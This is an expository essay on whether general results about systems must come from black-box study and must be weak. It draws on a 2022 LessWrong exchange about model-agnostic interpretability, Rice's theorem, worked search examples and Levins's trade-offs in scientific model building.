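# Generality and strength of results: when a system should be treated as a black box

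## What the claim says and where it was made

A black box is a system that someone studies only through its inputs and outputs, without using any facts about how it works inside. Structural analysis, also called white-box analysis, uses some of those facts. People disagree about which approach leads to general knowledge. On one view, studying a system's internals reveals things peculiar to that system, so the most general insights must come from black-box study, and those insights tend to be weak. Philosophers of science, complexity theorists, statisticians and economists have long argued over versions of this view.

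The claim appeared in unusually blunt form in November 2022, in the comments under a short post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much discussion of AI safety. In the post, published on 11 November, Jessica Rumbelow gave her reasons for pursuing "model-agnostic" interpretability, work she did at SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Interpretability is the study of why a machine-learning model produces the outputs it does. Rumbelow defines a model-agnostic method as one that treats the model as a black box. It needs no access to gradients (how much the output would change if a number in the model changed slightly) or activations (the values the model's internal units take while it runs), and it assumes nothing about the architecture (how the model's parts are arranged). Her examples of what might be in the box include a deep neural network, a set of water-filled pipes,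 and a human with a sheet of instructions.

The only way to study such a box is to change the input and watch the output. Rumbelow's example was an image classifier and its score for "dog". Disturbing one patch of the image at a time and recording how the score changes produces a map of the regions that the score depends on. The same procedure works on text, tables and time series with little adjustment. Some other black-box methods look for the input that maximizes a chosen output, which requires a searchable space of inputs. A method can therefore work on any model but only on some kinds of data.

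She wanted such methods because she worried that the AI system that turns out to be dangerous might not descend from the GPT models, and that techniques fitted to today's networks might not transfer to it. She guessed that adapting them would be hard even if the new design were still a feed-forward network trained by gradient descent, and she was quite uncertain how likely a bigger break was. She concluded only that if adaptation is hard and a break is at least somewhat likely, some of the field's effort should go to black-box methods.

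A commenter whom another participant calls John, very probably John Wentworth, objected to using "model-agnostic" only for black-box methods. Wentworth's essays defend "gears-level" models, which describe something of a system's internal structure. The commenter saw no reason why a method must be black-box to apply to a new architecture. He also expected AI alignment to need exactly the methods this usage excludes, those that use a model's internals and still work across architectures.

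Another commenter was unsure about that. The reply was that anyone who declines to black-box a system must think there is something specific in its structure, and that relying on that specific thing ends the agnosticism. The plainest statement of the claim came next: "You have to black box if you want maximally general insights."

Another commenter saw a different difficulty. They pointed out that general models are easy to find, since any deterministic AI system can be described, without loss of generality, as a Turing machine (Alan Turing's idealised computer, with a tape of symbols and a finite table of rules). Researchers rarely use this description because they can prove so little that is useful with it. For example, no procedure can decide, for every Turing machine and every input, whether the machine will ever stop. It also remains unknown whether P equals NP, or roughly, whether every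 problem with quickly checkable answers is also quickly solvable. The commenter was curious what description John would find that covers both today's deep learning and whatever comes after it, and still supports useful theorems.

That reply is a more serious objection to the slogan than its mild tone suggests. A Turing machine has internal structure, and a description in terms of tape and rules covers every deterministic program without treating any of them as a black box. Maximal generality therefore does not require a black box. The example does support the claim that results about everything tend to be weak, but the slogan conflates this with the separate claim that such results must come from black boxes.

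### The same equation in a survey and a textbook

Four years before the comment, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) had made the same equation part of a taxonomy in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*. They reviewed methods for explaining classifiers, programs that assign a label to a record, such as "high risk" to a loan applicant. The most common approach, which they call reverse engineering, begins with queries, each consisting of an input to the black box and the output it returns. The investigator sends in many records, collects the labels, and trains a readable model, such as a decision tree, to reproduce them. The readable model's fidelity measures how well its labels match those of the black box.

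Guidotti and colleagues call a method generalizable if it only queries the model and doesn't use the model's "internal peculiarities". An older term for such methods is pedagogical, as opposed to decompositional. One of their examples is Trepan, which Craven and colleagues published in 1996 as a tool for neural networks. Trepan grows a decision tree by querying the network. It can use the network to label as many records as it needs, so even the splits near the bottom of the tree are based on plenty of data. The procedure doesn't depend on the model being a neural network, so it would work equally well on a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on the answer.

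In 1998, Chipman and colleagues instead looked inside the model, with a method for collections of trees. They measured how much the trees differ, grouped similar ones, and offered a typical tree from each group as the explanation. The method can't be applied to a neural network, which contains no trees to compare. The commenter would be right if every method that looked inside a model were like this one.

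But the survey's definitions leave a gap. Under them, a method is "generalizable" if it only queries the model, and "not generalizable" if it inspects the internals of only the type of model it was designed for. Integrated gradients, a 2017 method, fits neither definition well. It uses gradients, so it is not a pure query method, but it runs on any model whose output varies smoothly with its input, from a simple weighted sum to a deep network. The survey's summary table has a yes-or-no column for "General", which cannot record that a method uses the internals of many different kinds of model, and the entry for integrated gradients is blank.

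*Properties of Explanations*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, treats the same division as a matter of degree. Following Robnik-Sikonja and Bohanec, it uses "translucency" for how much a method relies on looking into the model and "portability" for the range of models it works with. A more translucent method has more information to use but is less portable. This is closer to the full claim than the survey's version because it identifies what the black-box investigator gives up. The tradeoff is probably a fair rule of thumb for existing tools, but it would be a law only if every internal fact belonged to a narrow family of models, and the chapter doesn't argue for that.

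In disputes about auditing, the association is sometimes nearly the opposite. mathbabe's *black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog of the algorithm auditor Cathy O'Neil, answers critics who think black-box methods are poorly suited to building a "generalizable understanding". The critics' worry, as she reports it, is that an auditor without inside access does not know which weird inputs might set off strange behaviour and has to rely on heuristics. O'Neil replies that she uses all the historical data she can get, not heuristics or invented inputs, and so sees how the system treated actual people. That is a good answer about how the system has behaved so far, but a weaker one about inputs that no one has yet sent, which were the critics' concern.

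Guidotti and colleagues treat black-box study as the kind that generalizes, while the auditing critics think it generalizes badly. Both can be right, because the survey covers how many types of model a method will work on, and the critics are asking how far a finding about one model extends to new inputs.

### Where the boxes came from

The vocabulary is older than these disputes. In *The Role of Models in Science*, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1945) distinguished closed-box problems from open-box ones. An investigator can reach a closed box only through its inputs and outputs, and boxes with different internal workings may give the same output for the same input. Rosenblueth and Wiener thought that scientific problems start as closed boxes and that science advances by opening them, so they were not recommending keeping boxes closed for the sake of generality.

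Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, gave the black box its standard form. An engineer receives a sealed box, can apply any voltages or shocks to its input terminals and record whatever appears at its output terminals, and has to deduce what he can about the contents. Ashby mentions that the problem sometimes came up literally, when a secret, sealed bomb-sight became defective and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to have it repaired or scrapped. He then extended the idea beyond electrical equipment, to brains among other things. The cyberneticians, researchers around Wiener and Ashby who studied control and communication in machines and animals, never quite settled on one meaning for the term. *Building the Black Box* (2020) traces the concept from an unnamed idea about inputs and outputs to "white boxes" that might replicate black ones.

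*Black-box vs glass-box methods*, a post on Humanist, a discussion list for the digital humanities, gives a modern definition of the black-box method as a strategy for investigating something without knowledge or assumptions about its internal make-up. Rumbelow's definition also requires that the investigator have no access to the inside and make no assumptions about it. These conditions usually occur together, but an investigator may be unable to open a box and still know something about how it works, for instance from its designer. Under the definitions given at the start of this subject, using that knowledge is already structural analysis, even if no one opens the box.

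### Three senses of "general"

The class of a statement or guarantee is the set of systems it covers. The generality of a statement is the size of the class of which it is true. "The angles add up to 180 degrees" is true of every flat triangle, so it is more general than "each angle is 60 degrees", which is true only of equilateral triangles. Strength is how much a statement rules out about each member of its class. The second statement is stronger because it fixes all three angles rather than only their sum. A guarantee about a procedure is stronger if it ensures better performance, such as fewer steps, a tighter bound on the error, or more cases decided.

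The generality of a method is how many kinds of system people can apply it to, which is different from the generality of its results. A thermometer works on soup, bathwater and children, but a reading of 80 degrees describes only one pot of soup at one moment. A widely applicable method can also involve looking inside the system. Anatomists can use dissection on any animal, for example, and it is about as far from black-box study as one can get.

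The generality of a finding is how well something learned about one system holds under new conditions or in other systems. A doctor who reads that a drug lowered blood pressure in a trial of young adults wants to know whether it will do the same in an eighty-year-old patient. The result may not hold for that patient even if the trial's method can be used on people of any age.

Another commenter on Rumbelow's post gave a hypothetical example in which a very general method produces a finding that generalises poorly. A classifier recognises dolphins by background colour when the animal is in water, and by shape when the background is not blue. An investigator who alters patches only in the water pictures will conclude that the classifier relies on colour. The technique can be run on any image classifier, but this conclusion fails for the same classifier on the next picture of a dolphin out of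 the water. Someone who had found the circuit (a group of connected units inside the network) responsible for the water case could try to work out when it becomes active, and so learn something about the model as a whole. The example shows only that the failure is possible. Experiments on actual networks would be needed to find out how often it happens and whether circuits do better.

The 2022 exchange mixes these senses. Rumbelow wanted methods that she could still use after the architecture changed, and John's objection was also about methods. The reply to him was about "insights", which are statements, and the Turing machine comment was about how strong a statement can be when it covers an enormous class. Someone could consistently agree with John about methods and still think that the most general statements are weak.

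### A worked example: finding an entry in a list

The task is to find a given number in a list of 1,000,000 different numbers, or to establish that it is missing. The only permitted move is a look-up, which means naming a position and reading the number there.

If the searcher knows nothing about the order, any search method can take 1,000,000 look-ups in the worst case, because after 999,999 misses the number may still be in the last unread position.

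Now suppose the numbers are sorted from smallest to largest. The searcher reads the middle one. If it is too large, so is everything to its right, and the searcher can discard that half of the list. At most 500,000 positions remain, then 250,000, and so on. Since 2²⁰ (1,048,576) is more than a million, 20 look-ups always suffice. For a list of *n* entries, the worst case falls from *n* look-ups to log₂ *n*, rounded down, plus one.

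The guarantee for sorted lists is 50,000 times better but covers far fewer lists. A million different numbers can be arranged in 1,000,000! orders (a million factorial, which has more than 5.5 million digits), and exactly one of those runs from smallest to largest. Reading from front to back works on all of them, so its guarantee is more general but weaker. A method can also be applied to a system that its guarantee doesn't cover. The halving method will run on a shuffled list and return an answer, but it may report that a number is missing when it is there.

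Both searchers can look up one position at a time. They differ only in that one of them knows something about how the entries are arranged. Halving uses that knowledge, which makes it a structural method even though it only sends queries. In this example, the entire gain comes from the condition about assumptions in Rumbelow's definition, not the condition about access.

A list can also be partly sorted. If the searcher knows only that every number is within 10 places of its position in the sorted list, a middle number that is too large still lets them rule out everything 20 or more places to its right. They can keep halving the list with that margin and then read the last few dozen positions one by one, which takes fewer than 100 look-ups in total. Only one order meets the strict condition, while the number of orders that meet this looser one has more than 690,000 digits. Yet the guaranteed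 limit on look-ups is at most five times higher than for a sorted list, and still at least 10,000 times lower than for an arbitrary one.

A few look-ups cannot confirm that an unfamiliar list is sorted. Someone has to read all 1,000,000 entries, because any unread entry could be out of place. The 20-step search is useful to a person who already knows how the list came to be in order, or who expects to search it often enough to justify sorting it.

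## The argument step by step

Behind the slogan is an argument with seven steps.

1. Anyone who studies the inside of a system relies on some fact about its structure.
2. A fact about a system's structure is specific to systems built in that way.
3. Therefore a result that relies on such a fact covers only those systems.
4. A black-box result relies on no such fact, so it can cover every system.
5. Therefore the most general results are black-box results.
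6. The more systems a result has to cover, the less it can rule out about each of them.
7. Therefore the most general results are weak.

In the 2022 exchange, the reply to John amounts to steps 1 to 5, and the remark about Turing machines amounts to steps 6 and 7. These two parts need to be tested separately. The idea that covering more systems means ruling out less about each resembles a trade-off that the biologist Richard Levins described for scientific models. Part of the idea is correct and has a very short proof.

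### What a narrower class can add

Suppose every system in a class *A* also belongs to a larger class *B*. Then any statement that is true of every member of *B* is also true of every member of *A*.

Narrowing a class from *B* to *A* therefore keeps every statement that was true of all its members, and it can add more. If *B* is larger than *A*, it adds at least "this system belongs to *A*", which is false of some members of *B*. Guarantees also remain at least as strong. For example, the worst case over sorted lists cannot be worse than the worst case over all lists, because the second group includes the first.

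The proof does not show how much studying a narrower class strengthens the results. A researcher who studies only computer programs with an even number of characters, instead of all programs, gains almost nothing, since adding a space to an odd-length program makes its length even. Restricting a search to sorted lists, however, cuts a million look-ups to 20.

The proof also does not show that statements about large classes are weak in any absolute sense. For example, every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from the order of the factors. This statement covers infinitely many numbers and implies a great deal about each. The proof applies equally to statements about outputs and statements about internal parts, so it does not depend on whether a system is treated as a black box.

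### Structure that many systems share

The weak step in the argument is the inference from "this result used internal structure" to "this result is specific to one structure". A result that relies on a fact about a system's internals is limited to systems where that fact is true. There may be few such systems, or they may include every system the investigator cares about.

A computer with *k* bits of memory, counting the bits that record its place in the program, can be in at most 2ᵏ different states. If it runs without further input for more than 2ᵏ steps, it must have repeated a state. A deterministic machine does the same thing each time it is in the same state, so from then on it loops and never halts. Anyone who knows *k* can therefore determine whether the machine will halt by waiting until it either halts or runs for more than 2ᵏ steps.

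This argument shows that a result can be structural, very general and weak at once. It is structural because it relies on what is inside the machine, namely states, a memory of known size, and a fixed rule that leads from each state to the next. It is very general because it applies to every deterministic digital computer with a finite memory, whatever its chips or software. It is weak, and close to useless, because for a memory of only 300 bits the wait is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps.

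Other structural results depend on a property that very different systems can have. If a single bridge connects two halves of a road network, every drive from one half to the other crosses that bridge. The same reasoning works for railways, power grids and water pipes. An engineer has to look at a network's layout to find such a link, but the theorem applies to any kind of network that has one.

A defender of the slogan can fairly object that this is a trick. "If a system has property P, then Q" is trivially true of every system without P, and we learn nothing about those systems from it, so we should count only the systems that have P. But then the generality of a structural result depends on how common P is. That has to be investigated, because it doesn't follow from the fact that P concerns the inside of the system.

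Wentworth partly agrees with the slogan. According to *gears level*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, he holds that gears-level models make testable predictions about a system's internals, separate from its visible behaviour. In a discussion under one of his posts, he wrote that once a model divides a system into even two parts, it applies only to systems with the relevant parts.

His example there was game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theory won't help design a calculator or find a short path through a maze. But a model that assumes only "several agents who affect each other" can apply to firms, voters or armies, and can treat each agent as a black box. Wentworth's concession is correct if the class is everything that exists, but it gives up much less for the classes that people usually study.

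### Rice's theorem

The class of all computer programs is a good test of whether weak results come from treating a system as a black box or from the size of the class, because an investigator who has a program's text has complete access to its inner workings.

A program computes a function, which specifies the output, if any, that the program gives for each input. A property of such functions is non-trivial if some programs compute a function with the property and others don't. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that, for any non-trivial property, no program can always determine correctly from the text of an arbitrary program whether its function has that property.

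*A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) gives the example of whether a program, if it halts, produces the Fibonacci sequence. Another of its examples, whether a program leaves part of the memory untouched, strictly needs a separate argument, because two programs can compute the same function and use memory differently. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) briefly describes the theorem as the result that no computer can decide any non-trivial property of a program from its code. This description also needs to be restricted to properties of the function the program computes, since any text editor can tell whether a program contains the word "if".

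The proof starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a program will ever stop, which no program can answer in every case. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates the next step with the successor function, which takes a number *n* and returns *n* + 1. Suppose someone had a checker that could always tell from a program's text whether it computes this function. They could then solve the halting problem for any program *p* and input *x*:

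1. Write a new program *t*. Given a number *n*, it first runs *p* on *x*, ignores the result, and then returns *n* + 1.
2. If *p* halts on *x*, then *t* always gets to its last instruction, so it computes the successor function.
3. If *p* never halts on *x*, then *t* never returns anything, so it doesn't compute the successor function.
4. Give the text of *t* to the checker. Its verdict on *t* reveals whether *p* halts on *x*.

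We never have to run *t*, so there is no risk of waiting forever. Since no program can solve the halting problem, the checker cannot exist. The same construction works for any other non-trivial property. We assume that a program that never returns lacks the property (if it has the property, we use the opposite property instead). We then replace "return *n* + 1" with some program that has the property.

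The imagined checker has the full source code and can run any computation on it, such as searching the text, simulating the program for a million steps, or comparing it with other programs. It still fails, because it has to be right about every possible program.

The theorem is both very general and strong, since it rules out infinitely many checkers at once. Its proof also depends on a fact about how programs work, namely that a programmer can paste the whole of one program into another. The proof doesn't depend on what *p* contains, but it does require *p* to have a text. Every program has one, so relying on this structure doesn't make the theorem less general.

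Stronger results are possible for a smaller class of programs. In a language whose only loops run a number of times fixed before they start, every program halts, so the halting problem doesn't arise. Programmers routinely accept a similar restriction when they use a type checker, which looks for operations on the wrong kind of data. It rejects some harmless programs so that it can give a guarantee about those it accepts. Rice's theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program does what it should.

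#### What the code adds to the queries

A more refined comparison, between a program's text and an oracle for the same function, gives the slogan some support. An oracle is an imagined black box that answers each query in one step. The question is whether we can determine anything about the function from the program's text that we could not determine by querying the oracle. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) reviews the known results and adds a new one.

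For the class of all programs, an investigator can confirm exactly the same properties from the code as from the oracle. To confirm a property is to have a procedure that stops with "yes" whenever the property holds, but may run forever when it doesn't. For programs that halt on every input, the code and the oracle still allow the same yes-or-no decisions. In 1958, however, Richard Friedberg constructed a property of such programs that an investigator can confirm from the code but not from the oracle.

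So at the widest generality, we gain nothing of this kind by opening the box. This differs slightly from the slogan, because anyone who has the code can also run it, and so never has to keep the box closed for the sake of generality. The comparison also ignores speed. In practice, people often read code because running it on enough inputs would take too long.

Hoyrup's own result concerns narrower classes, such as the primitive recursive functions, which programs can compute using only the restricted loops just described. For these classes, more can be determined from a program's code than from running it. An example uses a list of all the programs in such a language, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A function has the property in question if, for every *n*, at least one of the first *n* programs reproduces the function's first *n* outputs.

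Someone who has program 500 needs to check only the values of *n* from 1 to 499, because from 500 onwards program 500 is among the first *n* programs and reproduces its own outputs. Each check takes a finite time because every program in the language halts. Someone with only the oracle can never confirm the property, because however many outputs have passed, the next one may be a number that none of the permitted programs gives in that position. Hoyrup proves that properties built in this way, together with facts about finitely many outputs, generate everything one can decide from the code.

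The only part of the code that helps in this example is the program's number. Hoyrup and Rojas (2014), in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, found that the extra information in a program always amounts to an upper bound on the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. For example, if a 500-character program computes the function, the shortest one has at most 500 characters. An investigator who has the oracle and knows such a bound can confirm everything that the code would allow them to confirm. This explains why the code helps so little when the class is this wide.

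### What black-box investigators take for granted

According to step 4, black-box results have no such limits because they rely on no facts about the inside of the system. In practice, almost every black-box method relies on some. The commenter who brought up Turing machines under Rumbelow's post, *a case for model agnostic interpretability*, added in a footnote that this description assumes determinism (the same input in the same state always gives the same output), and that Rumbelow's methods seem to assume it already.

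Suppose an image classifier gives a picture a "dog" score of 0.80, and the score drops to 0.74 when the investigator covers the left ear. If the classifier is deterministic, the ear matters a little. But if the score for the untouched picture varies between 0.70 and 0.90 from one query to the next, the drop may mean nothing. The investigator can repeat each query many times and average the scores, but that works only if the system stays the same in the meantime.

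Some of the boxes on Rumbelow's list may change as they are queried. A person following a sheet of instructions gets tired or starts to remember earlier questions. Water-filled pipes may still hold pressure from the last experiment. A program could count its queries and change its behaviour after the thousandth, and an investigator who stopped at 999 would miss the change. Anyone who treats queries as repeatable assumes that the box has no memory or that someone can reset it. Both are facts about how the system works inside, so relying on them is already a little structural analysis.

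A black-box study also needs a fixed set of possible inputs, which the investigator has to choose in advance. Any input channel the investigator overlooks goes untested. For an image classifier, one such channel might be the file name attached to each picture.

An investigator who gives up all these assumptions has only a record of past queries and their outputs, which implies nothing about the output of the next query. The no-free-lunch theorem formalizes this difficulty for search methods. Results that truly assume nothing are very general but nearly empty. Useful black-box results also cover a restricted class of systems, usually a wide one, though the restriction often goes unstated.

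### Mazes and investments

Wentworth's 2019 post *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* makes the case for structure in terms of the effort required. Its main example is a maze. The usual way to solve one is to try a path, continue if it seems to lead towards the exit, and turn back at a dead end. This works reasonably well on most mazes and requires no knowledge of the layout.

Alternatively, a searcher can look for a long chain of walls that divides the maze in two and has only one opening. If the start and the finish are on opposite sides, every shortest path passes through the opening. If they are on the same side, no shortest path crosses the chain, and the searcher can ignore the other half. The searcher can reuse this fact when the start and finish change, because it depends only on the maze.

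Finding the chain may take as long as solving the maze. In an invented example, trial and error takes 10 minutes per route, while finding the chain takes 40 minutes and reduces each later search to 2 minutes. Both approaches have taken 50 minutes after five routes, and the chain saves time from the sixth route on. Wentworth therefore compares finding the chain to a capital investment, which costs more at first and pays off through repeated use.

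Wentworth also describes an experiment in which groups of people moved weights on a wheel to make it roll down a ramp as fast as possible. They found good settings by trial and error, but their predictions about settings they had not tried barely improved, so they had optimized the wheel without learning how it worked. Wentworth expects that people would learn more if they had to deal with many different wheels and ramps, but the experiment didn't test this.

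The other example is manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People in its native range developed a slow way of preparing it that removed the poison, probably over hundreds of years and without knowing the chemistry. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa but left out the steps, which seemed to have no purpose, and as a result people who ate a lot of it over many years fell ill. The recipe was valuable black-box knowledge, but knowing about the cyanide lets people do things the recipe doesn't, such as test a new cooking method or breed a less poisonous plant.

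Wentworth calls structural knowledge "permanent", which goes too far. If someone knocks a second hole in the chain of walls, the lesson about the single opening becomes wrong. Structural knowledge stays useful for as long as the relevant part of the structure stays the same. That part may well outlast a particular route or advertising campaign, but how long it lasts needs checking in each case.

A commenter under the post drew almost the opposite lesson about generality, writing that black-box approaches often generalize badly within a domain but well across domains. A doctor may learn less about medicine from a neural network than from a probabilistic graphical model, which represents how the variables in a problem depend on each other. But the same kind of network also works well for image recognition and transcription.

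Wentworth and the commenter use "general" in different senses. The commenter's "across domains" refers to the generality of a method, since people can train neural networks on data from almost any field. "Within a domain" refers to the generality of a finding. A network trained on one hospital's records may do badly at another hospital and need retraining. Wentworth's answer made the same distinction between black-box methods, which work on basically any system, and the models they produce, which have to be rebuilt when the system changes. Learning how to run A/B tests, which compare two versions of an advertisement on real customers, is therefore an investment, though the result of a single test usually isn't.

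The generality of a statement is another separate matter. "Every shortest path between the two halves goes through this opening" is true of one maze, but it is an instance of a theorem about bridges that is true of every network with a bridge. A person can discover the fact about the maze by studying that maze alone, and recognize the theorem in it. Structural work often leads to general statements in this way, which the argument from specificity does not account for.

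In *When Gears Go Wrong*, a short talk responding to Wentworth's post, mr-hire argues against studying internal structure too much. The talk recommends learning how things work in one's main field and in the problems one most wants to solve, and learning only a theory's inputs and outputs elsewhere. In game theory, for instance, that means knowing how to frame a problem so that the theory applies and what kind of solution to expect. As a rule of thumb, not a measurement, mr-hire estimates that this gives 80% of the benefit for 20% of the effort. When a listener asked how to test the advice, mr-hire suggested observing good problem-solvers, but admitted that this would show only that the approach is common and effective, not that it is best.

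The advice is sensible, but it is about how people should spend their time. A person who knows only the inputs and outputs of fifty theories still depends on someone else having worked out what is inside them.

### Which assumptions matter

If a structural result holds only under its stated assumptions, it applies only to the systems that meet them. Wentworth's *Don't Get Distracted by the Boilerplate* argues that such results often apply to more systems than that. A participant in the 2022 exchange suggested the post as his answer to how useful theorems could cover both current AI systems and their successors.

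The post begins with a theorem about functions that are continuous (no jumps), monotonic (an increase in any input increases the output) and unaffected by the order of their inputs. Wentworth states that one can transform any such function into addition. For multiplication of positive numbers, the transformation is the logarithm, since log(2 × 3 × 4) = log 2 + log 3 + log 4. He argues that the theorem's conditions matter less than they seem to. Without monotonicity, for example, one can still write the function as addition of vectors (lists of numbers). He calls such conditions boilerplate. A mathematician needs a specific setting to write a proof, and picks one that keeps the theorem simple.

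Wentworth thinks critics of economics and decision theory often mistake boilerplate for substance. One of his examples is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, under which anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms behaves as if maximizing the average value of some "utility" score. One axiom, completeness, requires the person to be able to compare any two options. Critics object that nobody has preferences about every possible state of the universe. Wentworth replies that completeness is there to keep the mathematics clean. He argues that the core idea also works locally, because a person without a consistent score over some small range of options will waste resources within that range.

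If he is right, a theorem's central idea can work in a much larger class than the one the theorem states, and structural results are more general than they look. He acknowledges that the relaxed versions are "slightly weaker", so even on his account, widening the class tends to weaken the result.

A commenter replied that whether the weaker forms keep the central concepts "is exactly what is at issue". The commenter argued that critics usually know about the weaker version but don't believe it, and that the strong version has a proof anyone can look up, while the weak one is usually supported only by hand-waving. The commenter asked for three real-world examples of people losing resources in the way Wentworth describes. Someone offered crossing the street, eating a pizza and posting a comment, which are all bets of a kind. None of them shows a person losing anything through inconsistent choices,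 so the request went unanswered.

The objection is a good one, because an informal claim that a theorem "basically" holds more widely lacks the proof that made the theorem trustworthy. Proving the weaker version answers it. Robert Aumann did this for the completeness axiom in a 1962 paper that the same commenter recommended, *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. Another participant first tried to defend completeness with the usual argument, in which a trader drains money from a person with circular preferences, but then noticed that it doesn't apply to people who cannot compare two options. After reading Aumann, they were content with his more general theorem, in which the utility score is no longer unique. They reasonably counted this in Wentworth's favour, although the support came from Aumann's proof.

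A later commenter pointed out that the theorem in Wentworth's opening example, as he states it, lacks an essential condition, associativity, which means that the grouping of the inputs makes no difference. Averaging two numbers is a counterexample. It is continuous and monotonic, and it does not depend on the order of the inputs. But the average of *x* and *x* is *x*, so a transformation *g* that turned averaging into addition, as the logarithm does for multiplication, would have to satisfy *g*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) + *g*(*x*). Then *g*(*x*) would be zero for every *x*, which would make the transformation useless.

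The same commenter listed several reasons why an assumption can seem inessential to a mathematician. Sometimes the proof works without it, and the theorem includes it only for historical reasons. Sometimes the wider result is true but needs a new and harder proof. And sometimes the wider result is false, and working out why gives a better understanding of the original. Friedberg's property shows that a natural extension can fail. For the class of all programs, an investigator can confirm the same properties with the code as with an oracle. This is no longer true for programs that always halt, even though the investigator can still make the same yes-or-no decisions with either.

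## Trade-offs in scientific model building

A mathematician who wonders whether a theorem needs an assumption can try to prove it without that assumption. Biologists can seldom do this, because they cannot write down a complete description of a forest or a fishery, let alone prove theorems from one. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) describes how they build models without such a description. Philosophers of science still argue over its claim that a general model must sacrifice realism or precision.

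Levins considered it naive to try to copy nature in full. Such a model might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, such as birth rates, that must be measured before the equations yield numbers. Some parameters would each take a lifetime to measure. Even good computers couldn't solve the equations, and any solution would be too complicated to mean anything to a human reader.

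So biologists simplify their models. Levins thought that they would like to maximize generality, realism and precision together, but that "this cannot be done". He described groups of researchers who had each given up one of these aims to get more of the other two, though he didn't define the three terms.

Many fishery biologists gave up generality. They kept only the parameters that affect their fish over a short period, measured them fairly accurately, and used a computer to get testable predictions for that situation.

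Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism. They used Volterra's predator-prey equations, which leave out time lags and the effect of crowding on a species' own growth. They hoped these omissions would matter as little as ignoring friction often does in mechanics.

Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur gave up precision. They assumed only that a curve rises or falls, or bends one way or the other, without choosing an equation for it. Their predictions were therefore comparisons, for example between island and mainland animals, rather than exact numbers.

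Even a model this flexible contains artificial assumptions, and its results may depend on them. Levins's remedy was to study the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify differently. He calls a result a robust theorem if the models agree on it, and sums up the method as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." One such theorem is that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broader range of conditions. He derived it from one model with two distinct habitats, another with a continuous range of environments, and a third that specified a single gene with two variants.

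He contrasts this with the claim that species with a high growth rate *r* have smaller populations on average. He says the claim follows from a standard growth equation, but that adding outside predators, which remove a fixed fraction *p* of the population per year, can reverse it. The population then settles at *K*(1 − *p*/*r*), where *K* is the number the environment can support. If *K* is 1,000 and *p* is 0.1, a species with *r* = 0.2 settles at 500 and one with *r* = 0.5 at 800, so the faster-growing species has the larger population.

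This procedure is a practical test for what Wentworth calls boilerplate, but it is weaker than a proof because models that agree may share an unnoticed mistake. Levins later conceded that agreement establishes the result only if the models cover every admissible alternative. Otherwise, agreement only adds confidence, and it adds more when the models differ more.

### Sufficient parameters

Levins also explains how a model can describe a system of a thousand variables with only a few. Population geneticists summarize the combined effect of an organism's gene interactions in one number, fitness, instead of following every interaction. Fitness represents how well organisms of a given type survive and reproduce. Levins calls such a quantity a sufficient parameter. A small set of sufficient parameters contains most of the important information about events at one level, such as the population,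 and replaces many more details from the level below.

Niche breadth, which measures how widely a species spreads over habitats, is another example. One of Levins's formulas squares the share of the species living in each habitat, adds the squares, and divides 1 by the total. A species spread evenly over four habitats has a breadth of 1/(4 × 0.25²), which is 4. A species with 90% of its members in one habitat and 10% in another has a breadth of 1/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2.

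A biologist can't tell from a niche breadth of 4 which four habitats a species lives in. Levins calls this the "many-to-one" property of such parameters, and he saw it as the source of both their usefulness and a new kind of imprecision. Changing conditions, patchy terrain and scarce food all have similar effects in his theorem about uncertain environments because they all add to uncertainty. A biologist who knows only the level of uncertainty needs a more detailed model to find out which of them caused it.

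A model can treat one level of a system as a black box and describe another, although the slogan from the 2022 exchange presents a choice between opening the system and leaving it closed. A geneticist who uses fitness, for example, treats the organism's physiology as a black box but describes what is inside the population, such as its gene variants and how parents pass them on. Leaving out physiology makes the model more general, and it can still explain something because it describes the population.

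### Is the conflict necessary?

Orzack and Sober (1993) supplied the missing definitions of generality, realism and precision in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*. A model is more general than another if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it takes into account more independent variables known to have an effect. It is precise if it generates point predictions, meaning single values rather than ranges or directions.

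They argued that, under these definitions, the three aims need not conflict. *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics* (Plutynski 2006) explains their main argument, which uses one model that contains another as a special case. The simpler model is d*N*/d*t* = *rN*, where *N* is the size of a population, d*N*/d*t* is how fast it changes, and *r* is the growth rate per head. The larger model adds a term for crowding: d*N*/d*t* = *rN* + *αN*². If *α* is zero, the crowding term disappears, so the larger model applies to every population that the simpler one does. It is also more realistic, because it includes the effect of density, and it still gives point predictions once *r* and *α* have values.

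In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), Levins replied that he had denied only that anyone can maximize all three aims together, not that all three can increase together. Modellers can easily improve a poor model in every respect. For example, they could make a good model worse in all three ways and then reverse the changes. The aims conflict once modellers have made the easy improvements and must give up some of one aim to gain more of another. Levins asked why anyone would ever stop adding terms to a model if extra terms always increased all three.

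This deals with the counterexample but doesn't prove the original claim. One model could in principle be the best possible in all three respects, and then there would be no conflict even at the limit. Levins acknowledges this and puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks population biology is like that. That seems reasonable, given how many cases he describes of biologists having to choose, but it leaves the claim as a well-supported generalization about scientific practice rather than a proven result.

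His objection to the crowding term is stronger. Zero is mathematically just another value of *α*, but a population without crowding behaves differently from one with even a little. If *r* is 0.5 and *α* is zero, the population grows without limit, but if *α* is −0.0001, it levels off at 5,000. Researchers also treat zero as special, since they test whether a coefficient differs from zero rather than from, say, −0.017. A model that covers every case by including dozens of possible factors, most of them set to zero, is only nominally general, because someone still has to investigate each factor.

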